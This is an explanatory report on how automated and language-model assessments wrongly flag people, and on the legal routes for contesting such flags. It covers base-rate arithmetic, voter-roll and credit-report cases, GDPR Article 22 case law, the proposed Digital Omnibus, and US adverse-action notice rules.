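# Recourse for people misjudged by large-scale automated AI assessments

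## How automated assessments misjudge people, and why nobody checks

An automated assessment is a judgment about a person that software produces before anyone has read the case. Lenders use these assessments to decide who gets a loan, and landlords and employers use them to screen applicants. Benefit offices use them to check claims, universities to check essays, and social media companies to check posts. The software can be a single rule about income or a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which takes in a text and evaluates it. The decision-maker (the "controller" in European data protection law) is the company or public body that uses the result and is responsible for its effects.

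A flag is an assessment that goes against the person, such as that they broke the rules, are not creditworthy, or probably cheated. A false flag is one that does not truly apply to the person, and recourse is any route by which that person can get it corrected. A practical objection to proposals for more recourse is that software now makes more assessments of people than any staff could read. Staff could not read them all, but whether they could read the cases of the people hurt by errors depends on how many there are, and calculating that requires knowing how a single assessment works.

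### From stored data to a consequence

Suppose a firm vets job applicants for a hospital that refuses to hire anyone who has threatened people online. The firm has an applicant's name, birth date and email address, and a large archive of public posts. Software uses her details to find the accounts in the archive that seem to be hers. A language model is then given the posts from those accounts and the text of the hospital's rule, and it estimates the probability that she broke the rule at, say, 0.83. This is above the firm's threshold of 0.8, so she is flagged, and the hospital's recruitment system drops her application without anyone at the firm or the hospital having read any of the posts.

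Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, put this chain into a compact notation. Let y stand for the fact that the decision-maker cares about, so that y = 1 if the applicant really made threats and y = 0 if she did not. A decision that matches y is correct by the decision-maker's own principles. But the decision-maker cannot observe y. It has to infer it from features x, measured properties that tend to go along with y, and it would like to flag people whenever the true probability p(x) exceeds a threshold τ. In practice it has neither the true probability nor the true features. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and whatever its files happen to hold, x̃. So the rule it really applies is this:

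flag if p̂(x̃) > τ

The decision threshold itself causes some misjudgments. Even with perfect data and a perfect estimate, a decision-maker that flags people at a probability of 0.8 or higher accepts that one in five of those exactly at 0.8 will be flagged wrongly. Freiesleben and colleagues call this inductive risk and treat how much of it to accept as an ethical choice.

Institutions also choose what happens after a system flags someone. US states use SAVE, a federal data-matching program, to look for noncitizens on their voter rolls. It had processed at least 67 million registrations, according to the Associated Press' *Critics fear a midterm purge*. Some states gave flagged people a month to prove that they were eligible, while others suspended their registrations immediately.

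### Four kinds of error

The simplest mistake is to judge the wrong person. When Ruth Allen applies for a flat, the landlord's screening software might link her to the eviction of another Ruth Allen who once lived in the same town. Something close to this happened to thousands of Americans. TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies, sold lenders an alert that marked people as matches for a Treasury Department list of people barred from doing business in the US for national security reasons. The software compared only first and last names, according to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's opinion in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020). It matched Sergio L. Ramirez, born in 1976, to two men with different middle names, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. For tax liens and bankruptcies, TransUnion always used at least one further identifier, such as an address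 or birth date. Facial recognition can also identify the wrong person. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

Software can also identify the right person but rely on wrong facts about them. For example, a program may cut a man's benefits in June because the office's files still show him in a job he left in March. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune traced many of SAVE's mistakes to stale records. SAVE checks Social Security data first, and people born abroad often get a Social Security number well before they become citizens, so the data may still list them as noncitizens. In Boone County, Missouri, more than half of the 74 voters whom SAVE flagged were citizens. One had registered at his own naturalization ceremony, with help from the county clerk's staff. Alabama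 made a similar mistake before the 2024 election, when it deactivated 3,251 voters after checking its rolls against old noncitizen identification numbers. According to Protect Democracy's *The SAVE tool, explained*, at least 2,074 of them were eligible, so at most 36% of the flags were right.

Automated assessments also misread what people write. If a woman posts a threat she has received and asks what to do about it, a model may flag her for making threats. Philosophers distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies that distinction to software that removes objections to hate speech along with the hate speech. Irony causes similar errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open language models on 11,315 posts that people had already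 labelled. The models called some posts antisemitic just because they contained an offensive or stereotypical term. They also mislabelled quotations and news-style reports, and mistook the name Kiké and a mistyped "likes" for slurs. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of violations it found, was 0.66 out of 1.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones presumably make mistakes less often. But neither a person nor a model can use context that is missing from the input. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) collected, for each language model it studied, up to 5,000 harmless comments that the model had classified as toxic. Each comment had fewer than ten words and contained no offensive terms.

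The fourth error is applying the wrong standard. For example, a forum bans unlabelled AI-generated pictures in 2026, and its software then flags a member for a picture from 2023. The software identifies the member and interprets the picture correctly, but it applies a rule that the forum did not have in 2023. The error is less obvious when people disagree about what a rule covers. Patel and colleagues used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which many governments have adopted and which critics dispute because of its examples about Israel. They also cite Aldreabi and Blackburn's earlier finding that changing the definition changes the toxicity scores. A post can therefore be a violation under one reasonable definition and acceptable under another, even if the model applies both correctly.

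In the notation above, mistaken identity and stale facts both corrupt x̃, the stored features. A misreading corrupts the estimate p̂. A wrong standard changes y, which is what the system is trying to detect. The repair depends on the type of error, so a better language model wouldn't help Sergio Ramirez, nor would a birth-date check help the woman who quoted a threat. A wrong standard is the hardest error to fit into Freiesleben and colleagues' scheme, which deliberately sets aside disputes over the decision-maker's own norms. If the forum's policy is that new rules cover only new posts, the member can hold the forum to that policy. If the forum does mean to punish old posts, she has to argue against the rule itself, which usually takes longer.

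### Past words and future payments

Research on automated decisions often uses lending as an example, but lending is in one respect a poor guide to the judging of posts, chats and essays. A lender has to predict whether an applicant will repay, and if it refuses the loan, there will never be a repayment record to check the prediction against. Even if the applicant can show that the lender has her income wrong, she cannot show that she would have repaid.

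Exam cheating, which Freiesleben and colleagues discuss alongside lending, is different because the student either cheated or did not, even though the school did not see it. A decision-maker judging someone's past words is in an even better position, because the post is stored, anyone with access can read it, and the person who wrote it can point to a sentence and explain what she meant.

Whether a remark was a joke may be open to dispute, and no later event will settle it. Two careful readers can disagree, and the archive may hold a reply without the remark it answered. A lender, by contrast, sees whether borrowers repay, and over thousands of loans it learns how good its estimates were, at least for the people it accepted.

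### Ten million people and ten thousand violations

Suppose a system assesses ten million people, 10,000 of whom broke a rule. It catches 95% of the rule-breakers and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else.

| | Broke the rule | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,950 | 59,450 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 9,940,050 | 9,940,550 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

The system is right about 99.5% of the people it assesses, and its owner could truthfully advertise that figure. Yet its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 9,500 out of 59,450, or about 16%. Five in six of the people it accuses did nothing wrong. The cause is the base rate, meaning how common the violation is to begin with. Half a percent is a small fraction, but here it is a small fraction of nearly ten million innocent people, and it swamps 95% of ten thousand guilty ones. With b for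 the base rate, s for the share of violations caught and f for the share of innocent people flagged, the general formula is:

precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

If a million of the ten million had broken the rule, the same software would make 950,000 correct flags and 45,000 false ones, so more than 95% of its flags would be right. A decision-maker can therefore learn very little about the reliability of flags in a population where violations are rare from an error rate measured on a test set where they are common. To get even half its flags right in the original example, the system would have to cut its false-flag rate from 0.5% to below 0.1%.

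TransUnion's alerts are an extreme case. After the company changed its matching rules, its false-positive rate fell from about 5% to about 0.5%, the figure in the example, but it presented no data showing that any of its matches was correct. Correct matches are probably rare. Thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with someone on the list, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh observed in a ruling covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue* (2021), and presumably very few people on the list apply for car loans.

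At ten minutes a case, reading all ten million assessments would take about 1.67 million hours, or more than 900 people working full time for a year. Reading only the flagged ones would take about 9,900 hours, or five or six people for a year. So it may be feasible to review the harmful assessments even if nobody can review all of them.

Reviewing the flagged cases does not find the 500 violators whom the system missed, some of whom may be harming others. Finding out how many there are requires random sampling of the people it did not flag. Ten minutes may also be too short to review a benefits file. And reviewing only flagged cases saves much time only when flags are rare. A lender that refuses three applicants in ten would still need half a million hours of review. But for systems that search large populations for rare misconduct, the objection that there are too many cases to review mostly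 fails.

### Why the flags go unread

When Utah reviewed its two million registered voters, driver's licence records left the citizenship of 71,314 people unclear. Running those names through the government's SAVE tool cut the number to 8,836, according to FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026). Staff in the state elections office then reviewed the remaining names and reduced them to 486. They wrote to all 486, got 52 replies, and could confirm one noncitizen on the rolls, who had not voted. The true number could be higher because most people didn't reply, but staff had already cleared more than 8,000 people without asking them for anything. If each of the 8,836 cases took ten minutes, reviewing them all would take under 1,500 hours.

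Florida's 2012 list of suspected noncitizens shrank similarly, from about 180,000 names to 2,600, then 198, then 85, according to PolitiFact. Some lists are more accurate. Across 97 Texas counties that had made some attempt at checking, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that more than 5% of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens. The true share could be higher, because some of those who never replied may also be citizens. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) gives 22% from a separate examination of the program. A decision-maker cannot know in advance how accurate its own list is, so it has to read some of the cases.

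Texas had only 2,724 names to check, which might have taken 450 hours, but the secretary of state's office sent them to the counties without reviewing them. Its spokesperson told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that the office is not an investigative agency. The federal official in charge of SAVE said it was up to the states to decide what to do with the results. Many counties, with little guidance, passed the task on to voters by writing to ask them for proof of citizenship. The state's Department of Public Safety already had that proof for some of them, and in Potter County a quick request to the department cleared three of the nine people on the list.

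I would not put this down to carelessness alone.

Incentives also discourage checking. A merchant who does business with someone on the Treasury list risks a harsh fine, while one who turns away an innocent customer loses only one sale. Huang and Grote, two philosophers of machine learning, write in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) that an institution may also prefer that people not find its errors, since discovery can bring a loss of trust or even liability.

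### Contesting a judgment, and what it takes

When decision-makers leave the checking to the person, the kind of help that person gets matters. Computer scientists have mostly worked on "algorithmic recourse", which is narrower than recourse in the everyday sense. It means advice on what to change to get a better result next time, such as telling a job applicant that one more internship would have got them to the interview. Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong at the time and should be reversed. Huang and Grote describe algorithmic recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, because the person accepts the decision and plans around it, whereas contesting is backward-looking and adversarial.

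Advice on how to get a better decision can be very different from the information needed to contest a wrong one, as the example of a mortgage applicant, Aisha, shows. A bank's system refuses her because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the ratio on file is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error or old data. Advice to pay down her debts would address a problem she does not have. She needs to see the figure in the bank's file. The facts useful for advice also tend to differ from those useful for a complaint. Advice has to concern things a person can change, such as savings or experience, whereas a complaint of discrimination depends on things she cannot change, such as race or age. Algorithmic recourse has almost nothing to offer people judged on their past words, because they cannot change what they wrote at the time.

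A person who wants to contest a flag has to know that it exists, understand what it is based on, show the error, get a hearing from someone with the power to change the result, and have the consequences corrected. Each step depends on the one before, and Ramirez had trouble at nearly all of them. He learned of the alert in 2011 only because a car salesman refused to sell to him and told him why. When he phoned TransUnion, staff repeatedly told him that his report carried no alert, and the copy they mailed him didn't show one. A separate letter the next day called him a "potential match" and gave the details of the two listed men, but it didn't explain how to dispute the match. He could easily show the error, because the dealer's report had his birth year and theirs on the same page. He got a hearing after he consulted a lawyer and wrote to the company, which then removed the alert.

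By that time his wife had bought the car in her own name and he had cancelled a family holiday abroad. TransUnion had sent the same letter to 8,184 other people. A jury awarded the group about $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit cut to about $40 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that some of the group had no right to sue, and that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to a possible lender could claim for the false alert itself.

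## The legal right to contest: GDPR Article 22 and similar laws

Sergio Ramirez got a hearing from TransUnion only after he consulted a lawyer. In the European Union, he might have had a statutory right to a hearing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits which decisions about people organisations may leave entirely to software. Where it allows such decisions, the person usually has the right to give their side, contest the result and have a human step in. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

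These rights are narrower than they sound. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has given two leading judgments on them, both about credit scores. *SCHUFA* (2023) addressed whether Article 22 applied, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed how much a company has to explain. The Court did not decide in either case whether the company had scored the woman involved correctly.

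### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A legal effect changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Article 22 would therefore probably protect the hospital applicant described in the previous section if she lived in the EU, because one program flagged her and another dropped her application.

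A decision that meets these conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must offer at least human intervention and a chance to respond to the decision and contest it. If the organisation relies on an authorising law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, which Article 22 does not list.

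A stricter rule applies to sensitive information such as health, religion and political opinions. An organisation may base an automated decision on it only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards. This could matter a great deal for systems that judge what people write, because posts often contain such information. A model that decides whether a remark about Israel is antisemitic will almost inevitably process information about the writer's politics. The company using it would presumably reply that it based its decision on the breach of its rules and not on the opinion, and it is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

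Even when the right to contest applies, it is weak. Article 22 sets no standard of proof and no grounds on which a decision must be reversed. The reviewer does not have to be independent, since the human intervention comes from the organisation that made the decision. Other parts of the GDPR help a little. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request, and a person it turns down can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court, where they can also claim compensation.

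### A loan, an account and a human who agrees

Suppose a man applies online for a €3,000 loan and the bank's software refuses him within seconds. This is close to the example in the GDPR's preamble, so Article 22 applies, and the bank will probably say it needed the decision to enter into a contract. If he asks for his data, he may find that the file still lists a debt he paid off two years ago. He can have the entry corrected and insist that a person at the bank look at the application again. But he has no right to the loan, even if he proves the file was wrong.

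The case is harder if a chatbot company closes a woman's account because its software classified her conversations as breaking the rules. The closure is a decision, and it was solely automated if nobody at the company read the conversations, but it may not affect her enough for Article 22 to apply. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, that depends on how far the decision changes her circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes her from something. She has a good case if she runs her translation business through the chatbot, but not if she used it twice for recipes.

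In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X, formerly Twitter, had made an automated decision under Article 22 when it made the account of Danny Mekić, a privacy researcher, harder to find. Mekić had posted a link to an article that criticised the European Commission's campaign for a law against child sexual abuse material, and X's software associated the post with the abuse itself. The court found the effect on him significant, partly because he used the account for his work. A permanent ban is more severe than reduced visibility, so a ban on a professional user should qualify more easily. However, the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere in Europe, and many users could not show that they lost work.

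The chatbot company would then invoke the contract exception, arguing that no human staff could police millions of conversations. That argument is weaker than it looks, because in the previous section's example of ten million people, five or six staff could read all the flagged cases in a year. Automation may be necessary to search the conversations but not to close the accounts. The company could also suspend an account automatically when it suspects something dangerous, and let a person decide whether to close it permanently.

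If software flags a benefits claim and an officer really considers the claim before stopping the payments, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. The data protection authorities' guidelines are meant to prevent organisations from avoiding Article 22 by adding a token human. They require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result and to consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

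A high rate of agreement between staff and software is weak evidence that the human review is a token one unless the software's precision is known. If only 16% of flags are right, as in the earlier example, careful reviewers will reject about five in six, and a team that confirms 95% of them is evidently not reviewing anything. But if 95% of the flags are right, a team that confirms 95% may be doing its job perfectly. A claimant who wants to prove rubber-stamping therefore needs figures that only the decision-maker has, or details such as how many seconds the officer spent on the case. Article 22 also has no test for whether even sincere reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

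### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

Many automated assessments pass from one organisation to another, which used to leave a gap in people's legal protection. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates credit scores but doesn't lend money. After a bank received a woman's score from SCHUFA and refused her a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but withheld further details, citing business confidentiality. After Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether Article 22 covered the score.

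SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that producing the score can itself be a decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, a poor SCHUFA score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The legal scholar Nathan Genicot explains the other half of the Court's reasoning in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, nobody would have owed the woman an explanation of the score that led to it. The bank could not explain the score because it had not calculated it, and the agency could explain it but would have had no duty to do so.

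The ruling applies well beyond banks. If the hospital in the previous section drops every applicant whom the vetting firm flags, the firm's flag is arguably a decision under Article 22, and a rejected applicant can demand reasons from the firm, which holds the evidence. The same would apply to a company that sells cheating scores to universities, if the universities nearly always act on them.

But as Genicot points out, this test means the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it as a cut-off and not a decision when another bank weighs it among other factors. The agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how the bank that buys the score will use it. Landlords, employers and insurers buy scores too. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and mentions that US law requires credit agencies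 to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how buyers use the scores. Genicot's approach would be simpler to apply and would spare claimants from having to prove how a bank uses a score, which they can rarely observe.

*SCHUFA* did not make credit scoring illegal. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German provision on using probability values to judge creditworthiness counted as legal authorisation. In individual claims since then, some German courts have awarded damages for unlawful scoring, while others have dismissed cases because the claimant could not show that the score had been decisive. Regulators can act without waiting for a claimant to prove this. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 over automated refusals of credit card applications. Some of the applicants had good credit, and the company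 had not properly explained the refusals when they asked.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what a company has to explain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused to sign or renew a €10-a-month contract with a woman whom the courts call CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then named Bisnode, which found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had told her only her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at its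 prediction.

That ruling was final and enforceable, but Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no new information after it. She applied to the City of Vienna, the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling, and the city refused on the ground that the company had already done its duty. She then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to help determine exactly what the company had to disclose.

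In the expert's view CK needed, at a minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had given her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for instance the range of ages that count alike

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, so the company was to list the scores it had produced with the same calculation in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have seen whether people with similar data got similar scores.

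The information Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to CK showed that she had very good credit, yet the profile actually used had led to the conclusion that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. If the two did not match, even a clear explanation of the favourable score was useless to her. The Vienna court therefore asked the CJEU whether the right to information includes a right to verify that information, since otherwise any company could give out false explanations.

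The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK won her first ruling. It held that when software alone makes a decision, the main purpose of the right to information is to let people use their right to respond and contest, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. The GDPR therefore gives them a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced in their case. The company must explain, concisely and clearly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied", however complex the system is.

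The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It said that neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a simpler explanation of how far different personal data would have changed CK's result.

From an explanation of this kind, CK might learn that she would have passed had she lived at another address. This counterfactual has the weakness that Huang and Grote identify in advice about how to get a better decision. It can describe the model perfectly without showing whether the address on file is hers. The Court dealt with that problem separately, basing the right to check whether the data are correct on the opening words of Article 15(1), which give people access to their data, rather than on point (h), which covers the logic. CK needs both rights because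 access to her data lets her find errors in the stored features x̃, while the explanation helps her find errors in the estimate p̂.

Counterfactuals may be more useful to people whom software has judged on their writing. "We would not have flagged you without the message of 4 March" identifies the disputed passage, so the writer can explain that she was quoting someone. She would also need to know which rule the company applied, and the phrase "principles actually applied" seems broad enough to include it. Companies that use large language models may struggle to show what was "actually" applied, because a model can produce a plausible reason on request that may not describe what led to the flag.

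The Court said CK was entitled to the profile the phone company had relied on, as part of her own data, if Dun & Bradstreet had never given it to her. If that profile differed from the one disclosed, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had reached the real result and why the two differed.

Austrian law denied people access, as a rule, whenever disclosure would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case. A company that believes disclosure would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

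I think this compromise is better for claimants than it first appears. CK cannot demand a year of other people's scores, but the Vienna court can obtain them and test whether the company's explanation is true. A company also can no longer decide alone what is secret. However, CK depends on an official to do the checking, and her experience with the City of Vienna shows the risk in that. The CJEU did not rule that she was creditworthy or order anyone to give her a phone contract. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, notes that the CJEU only interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court.

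### The Digital Omnibus

The wording of Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. Article 22 currently begins with a person's right not to be subject to an automated decision. The proposed version would instead list the circumstances in which organisations may make such decisions. Those circumstances are the same as before, so the new wording arguably prohibits the same decisions as the old.

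The more important change is in the contract exception. Under the Commission's version, an automated decision could qualify as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The fact that five or six people could have read the chatbot company's flagged cases would no longer count against automation.

The Commission defends the redraft on grounds of legal certainty. This defence has some merit, because a human with enough time could make almost any decision that software makes. If that possibility always ruled out the exception, no bank could rely on it for instant loans. The objection is that the word "necessary" would then barely restrict automation. An organisation could call automation necessary because it is cheaper, and people would lose their strongest argument for having a human read the case before the harm occurs. *The Digital Omnibus*, from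 EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, treats the redraft as weakening one of the GDPR's key safeguards.

All the versions keep the rights to human intervention, to respond and to contest. The redraft could change when a person looks at the case. Review before a decision protects everyone the software flags, including people who wouldn't know about the flag or ask for a review if it were available only on request.

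The proposal needs the agreement of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, and of the European Parliament. In March 2026 EDRi welcomed the first Council draft because it dropped the change to Article 22. The draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), goes back to the language of a right. But it keeps a recital, an explanatory paragraph in the preamble, under which an organisation is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the less intrusive one. The draft of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), has the same recital.

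A recital is not binding by itself, but courts can use it to interpret the law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU relied on recital 71 of the GDPR when it found a right to an explanation, which Article 22 does not mention. A future court could likewise use the new recital to read the contract exception broadly, even if the article itself barely changes.

The Council presidency, which drafts the compromises, seems to have seen no major reform in its text's treatment of automated decisions. In *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note to the governments, it listed the ways its text simplified the GDPR but did not include automated decisions. It also argued that simplification should not rewrite the law's core principles.

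Another part of the package could affect people who contest decisions just as much. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company could have tried to use this rule against someone who requested her file to contest a decision to turn her down. The Council's June draft requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. Some governments wanted to make it easier to refuse requests by letting organisations act on "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive. The presidency objected that this would restrict people's rights and did not fit recent CJEU case law.

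The governments were due to approve their position at the end of June, but Germany and seven others asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech industry association. The governments' ambassadors tried again on 7 October without success and agreed on 21 October. The last round brought stronger protection for trade secrets and a Commission report on whether the duties of small companies are proportionate, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against.

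The Parliament has not adopted a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects a common position in February. Negotiations between the two institutions can start only after that. The present Article 22 remains in force until they produce a law.

### Britain, the AI Act and two American states

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone without needing an exception. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or religion. In return, organisations must tell people about every significant automated decision and enable them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines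 a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and the UK regulator has long warned that rubber-stamping does not count.

British and EU law give fairly similar rights to someone whom software has already misjudged. Most lawful automated decisions in the EU rely on an exception to Article 22's ban, so people there also usually have to complain afterwards. The laws differ more for people who never complain, because an EU regulator can object that an organisation should not have automated the decision at all.

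Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain "high-risk" systems, including ones used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and detecting cheating in exams. The decision-maker has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also applies to decisions that are not fully automated, so it could help the benefit claimant whose officer followed a red mark, and whom Article 22 may not protect. But it does not include a right to contest the decision, and ordinary content moderation is not on the list of high-risk uses.

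Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In a separate set of amendments to the AI Act, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest. The Council adopted the amendments on 29 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The proposal did not postpone Article 86 by name, but the right depends on a system being legally high-risk, so people probably can't count on using it before the postponed rules apply.

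The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, though some states have passed their own laws. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the most ambitious. If someone suffered an adverse decision in an area such as employment, housing or lending, the act as passed entitled them to a statement of the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature delayed the act's start from February to the end of June 2026, then moved to replace it with a narrower law that would begin in January 2027.

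California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. People can ask how the technology was used in their case, and they can generally opt out of it. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. An account ban would not normally qualify as a significant decision, so the woman who lost her chatbot account would have a better chance of contesting the ban under the GDPR than under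 California's rules.

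## Notices, reasons and disputes: the US credit model

Americans have had something close to a right to contest credit decisions for half a century. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 lets people see and dispute the files that credit reporting agencies keep on them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 has required lenders since 1976 to give reasons when they refuse someone. Both laws rely on a letter, the adverse-action notice, rather than on limits to automation. The notice should reach everyone a lender turns down, including people who do not suspect a mistake. In Austria, CK had to ask for an explanation of her score and then go to court for it, whereas an American lender would have had to send her its reasons, or an offer of them, before she asked.

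### Who has to tell whom, and when

The ECOA's detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, issues and can amend. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and a customer within 30 days of closing an account or worsening its terms. The notice must either give specific reasons or explain how to get them. If an applicant asks for the reasons within 60 days, the lender must provide them within 30 days. A lender cannot just write that the applicant fell short of its minimum score or did not meet its internal policies.

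The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, requires the lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually scored, such as "age of automobile", even if an applicant would not see how they relate to repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no number of reasons, but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

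The FCRA's notice requirement covers more kinds of decision. Employers, landlords, insurers and anyone else who acts against a person because of a consumer report, the law's term for the information these agencies sell, must send a notice under § 1681m, which sets no number of days for doing so. The notice must name the agency, disclose any credit score used and the main factors that lowered it, and tell the person about the right to get a free copy of the report within 60 days and the right to dispute what is in it. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681k. Public record information for employment purposes*, an agency that reports arrests, lawsuits or similar records to an employer must itself either tell the person at the time or follow strict procedures to keep the records complete and up to date.

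A lender often combines the two notices in one letter, but neither can replace the other. The ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision, while the FCRA factors explain a score that the lender usually bought from someone else. If a lender refuses an applicant because his credit report shows unpaid debts, it must give the unpaid debts as its reason, not just say that it consulted a credit report.

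### How a lender picks the reasons

Lenders usually give their reasons as reason codes, standard phrases that each name one factor. Selecting the codes takes a calculation, and the result depends on a choice the applicant never sees.

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard, which gives points for each of five factors and adds them up. An applicant needs 200 points to pass, and Elena gets 145. To find out what hurt her most, the lender has to compare her with somebody. The commentary accepts two comparisons. One is with applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other is with all applicants. In either case the lender takes the average points r that the comparison group earned on a factor, subtracts Elena's points s, and ranks the factors by the difference:

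shortfall on a factor = r − s

| Factor | Elena's points | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 45 | 50 | 5 | 70 | 25 |
| Card balances compared with limits | 30 | 50 | 20 | 52 | 22 |
| Age of oldest account | 15 | 40 | 25 | 33 | 18 |
| Recent applications for credit | 35 | 45 | 10 | 41 | 6 |
| Time at current address | 20 | 17 | −3 | 24 | 4 |
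| Total | 145 | 202 | 57 | 220 | 75 |

If the lender gives two reasons and compares Elena with applicants who barely passed, her letter will list the age of her oldest account and her card balances. If it compares her with all applicants, the letter will list late payments and card balances. Late payments rank first in the comparison with all applicants but fourth in the other, because people who barely pass tend to have late payments too. A letter with four reasons would name the same four factors either way, in a different order. But if a lender's model uses 60 factors, the two comparisons could produce lists of four that have little in common.

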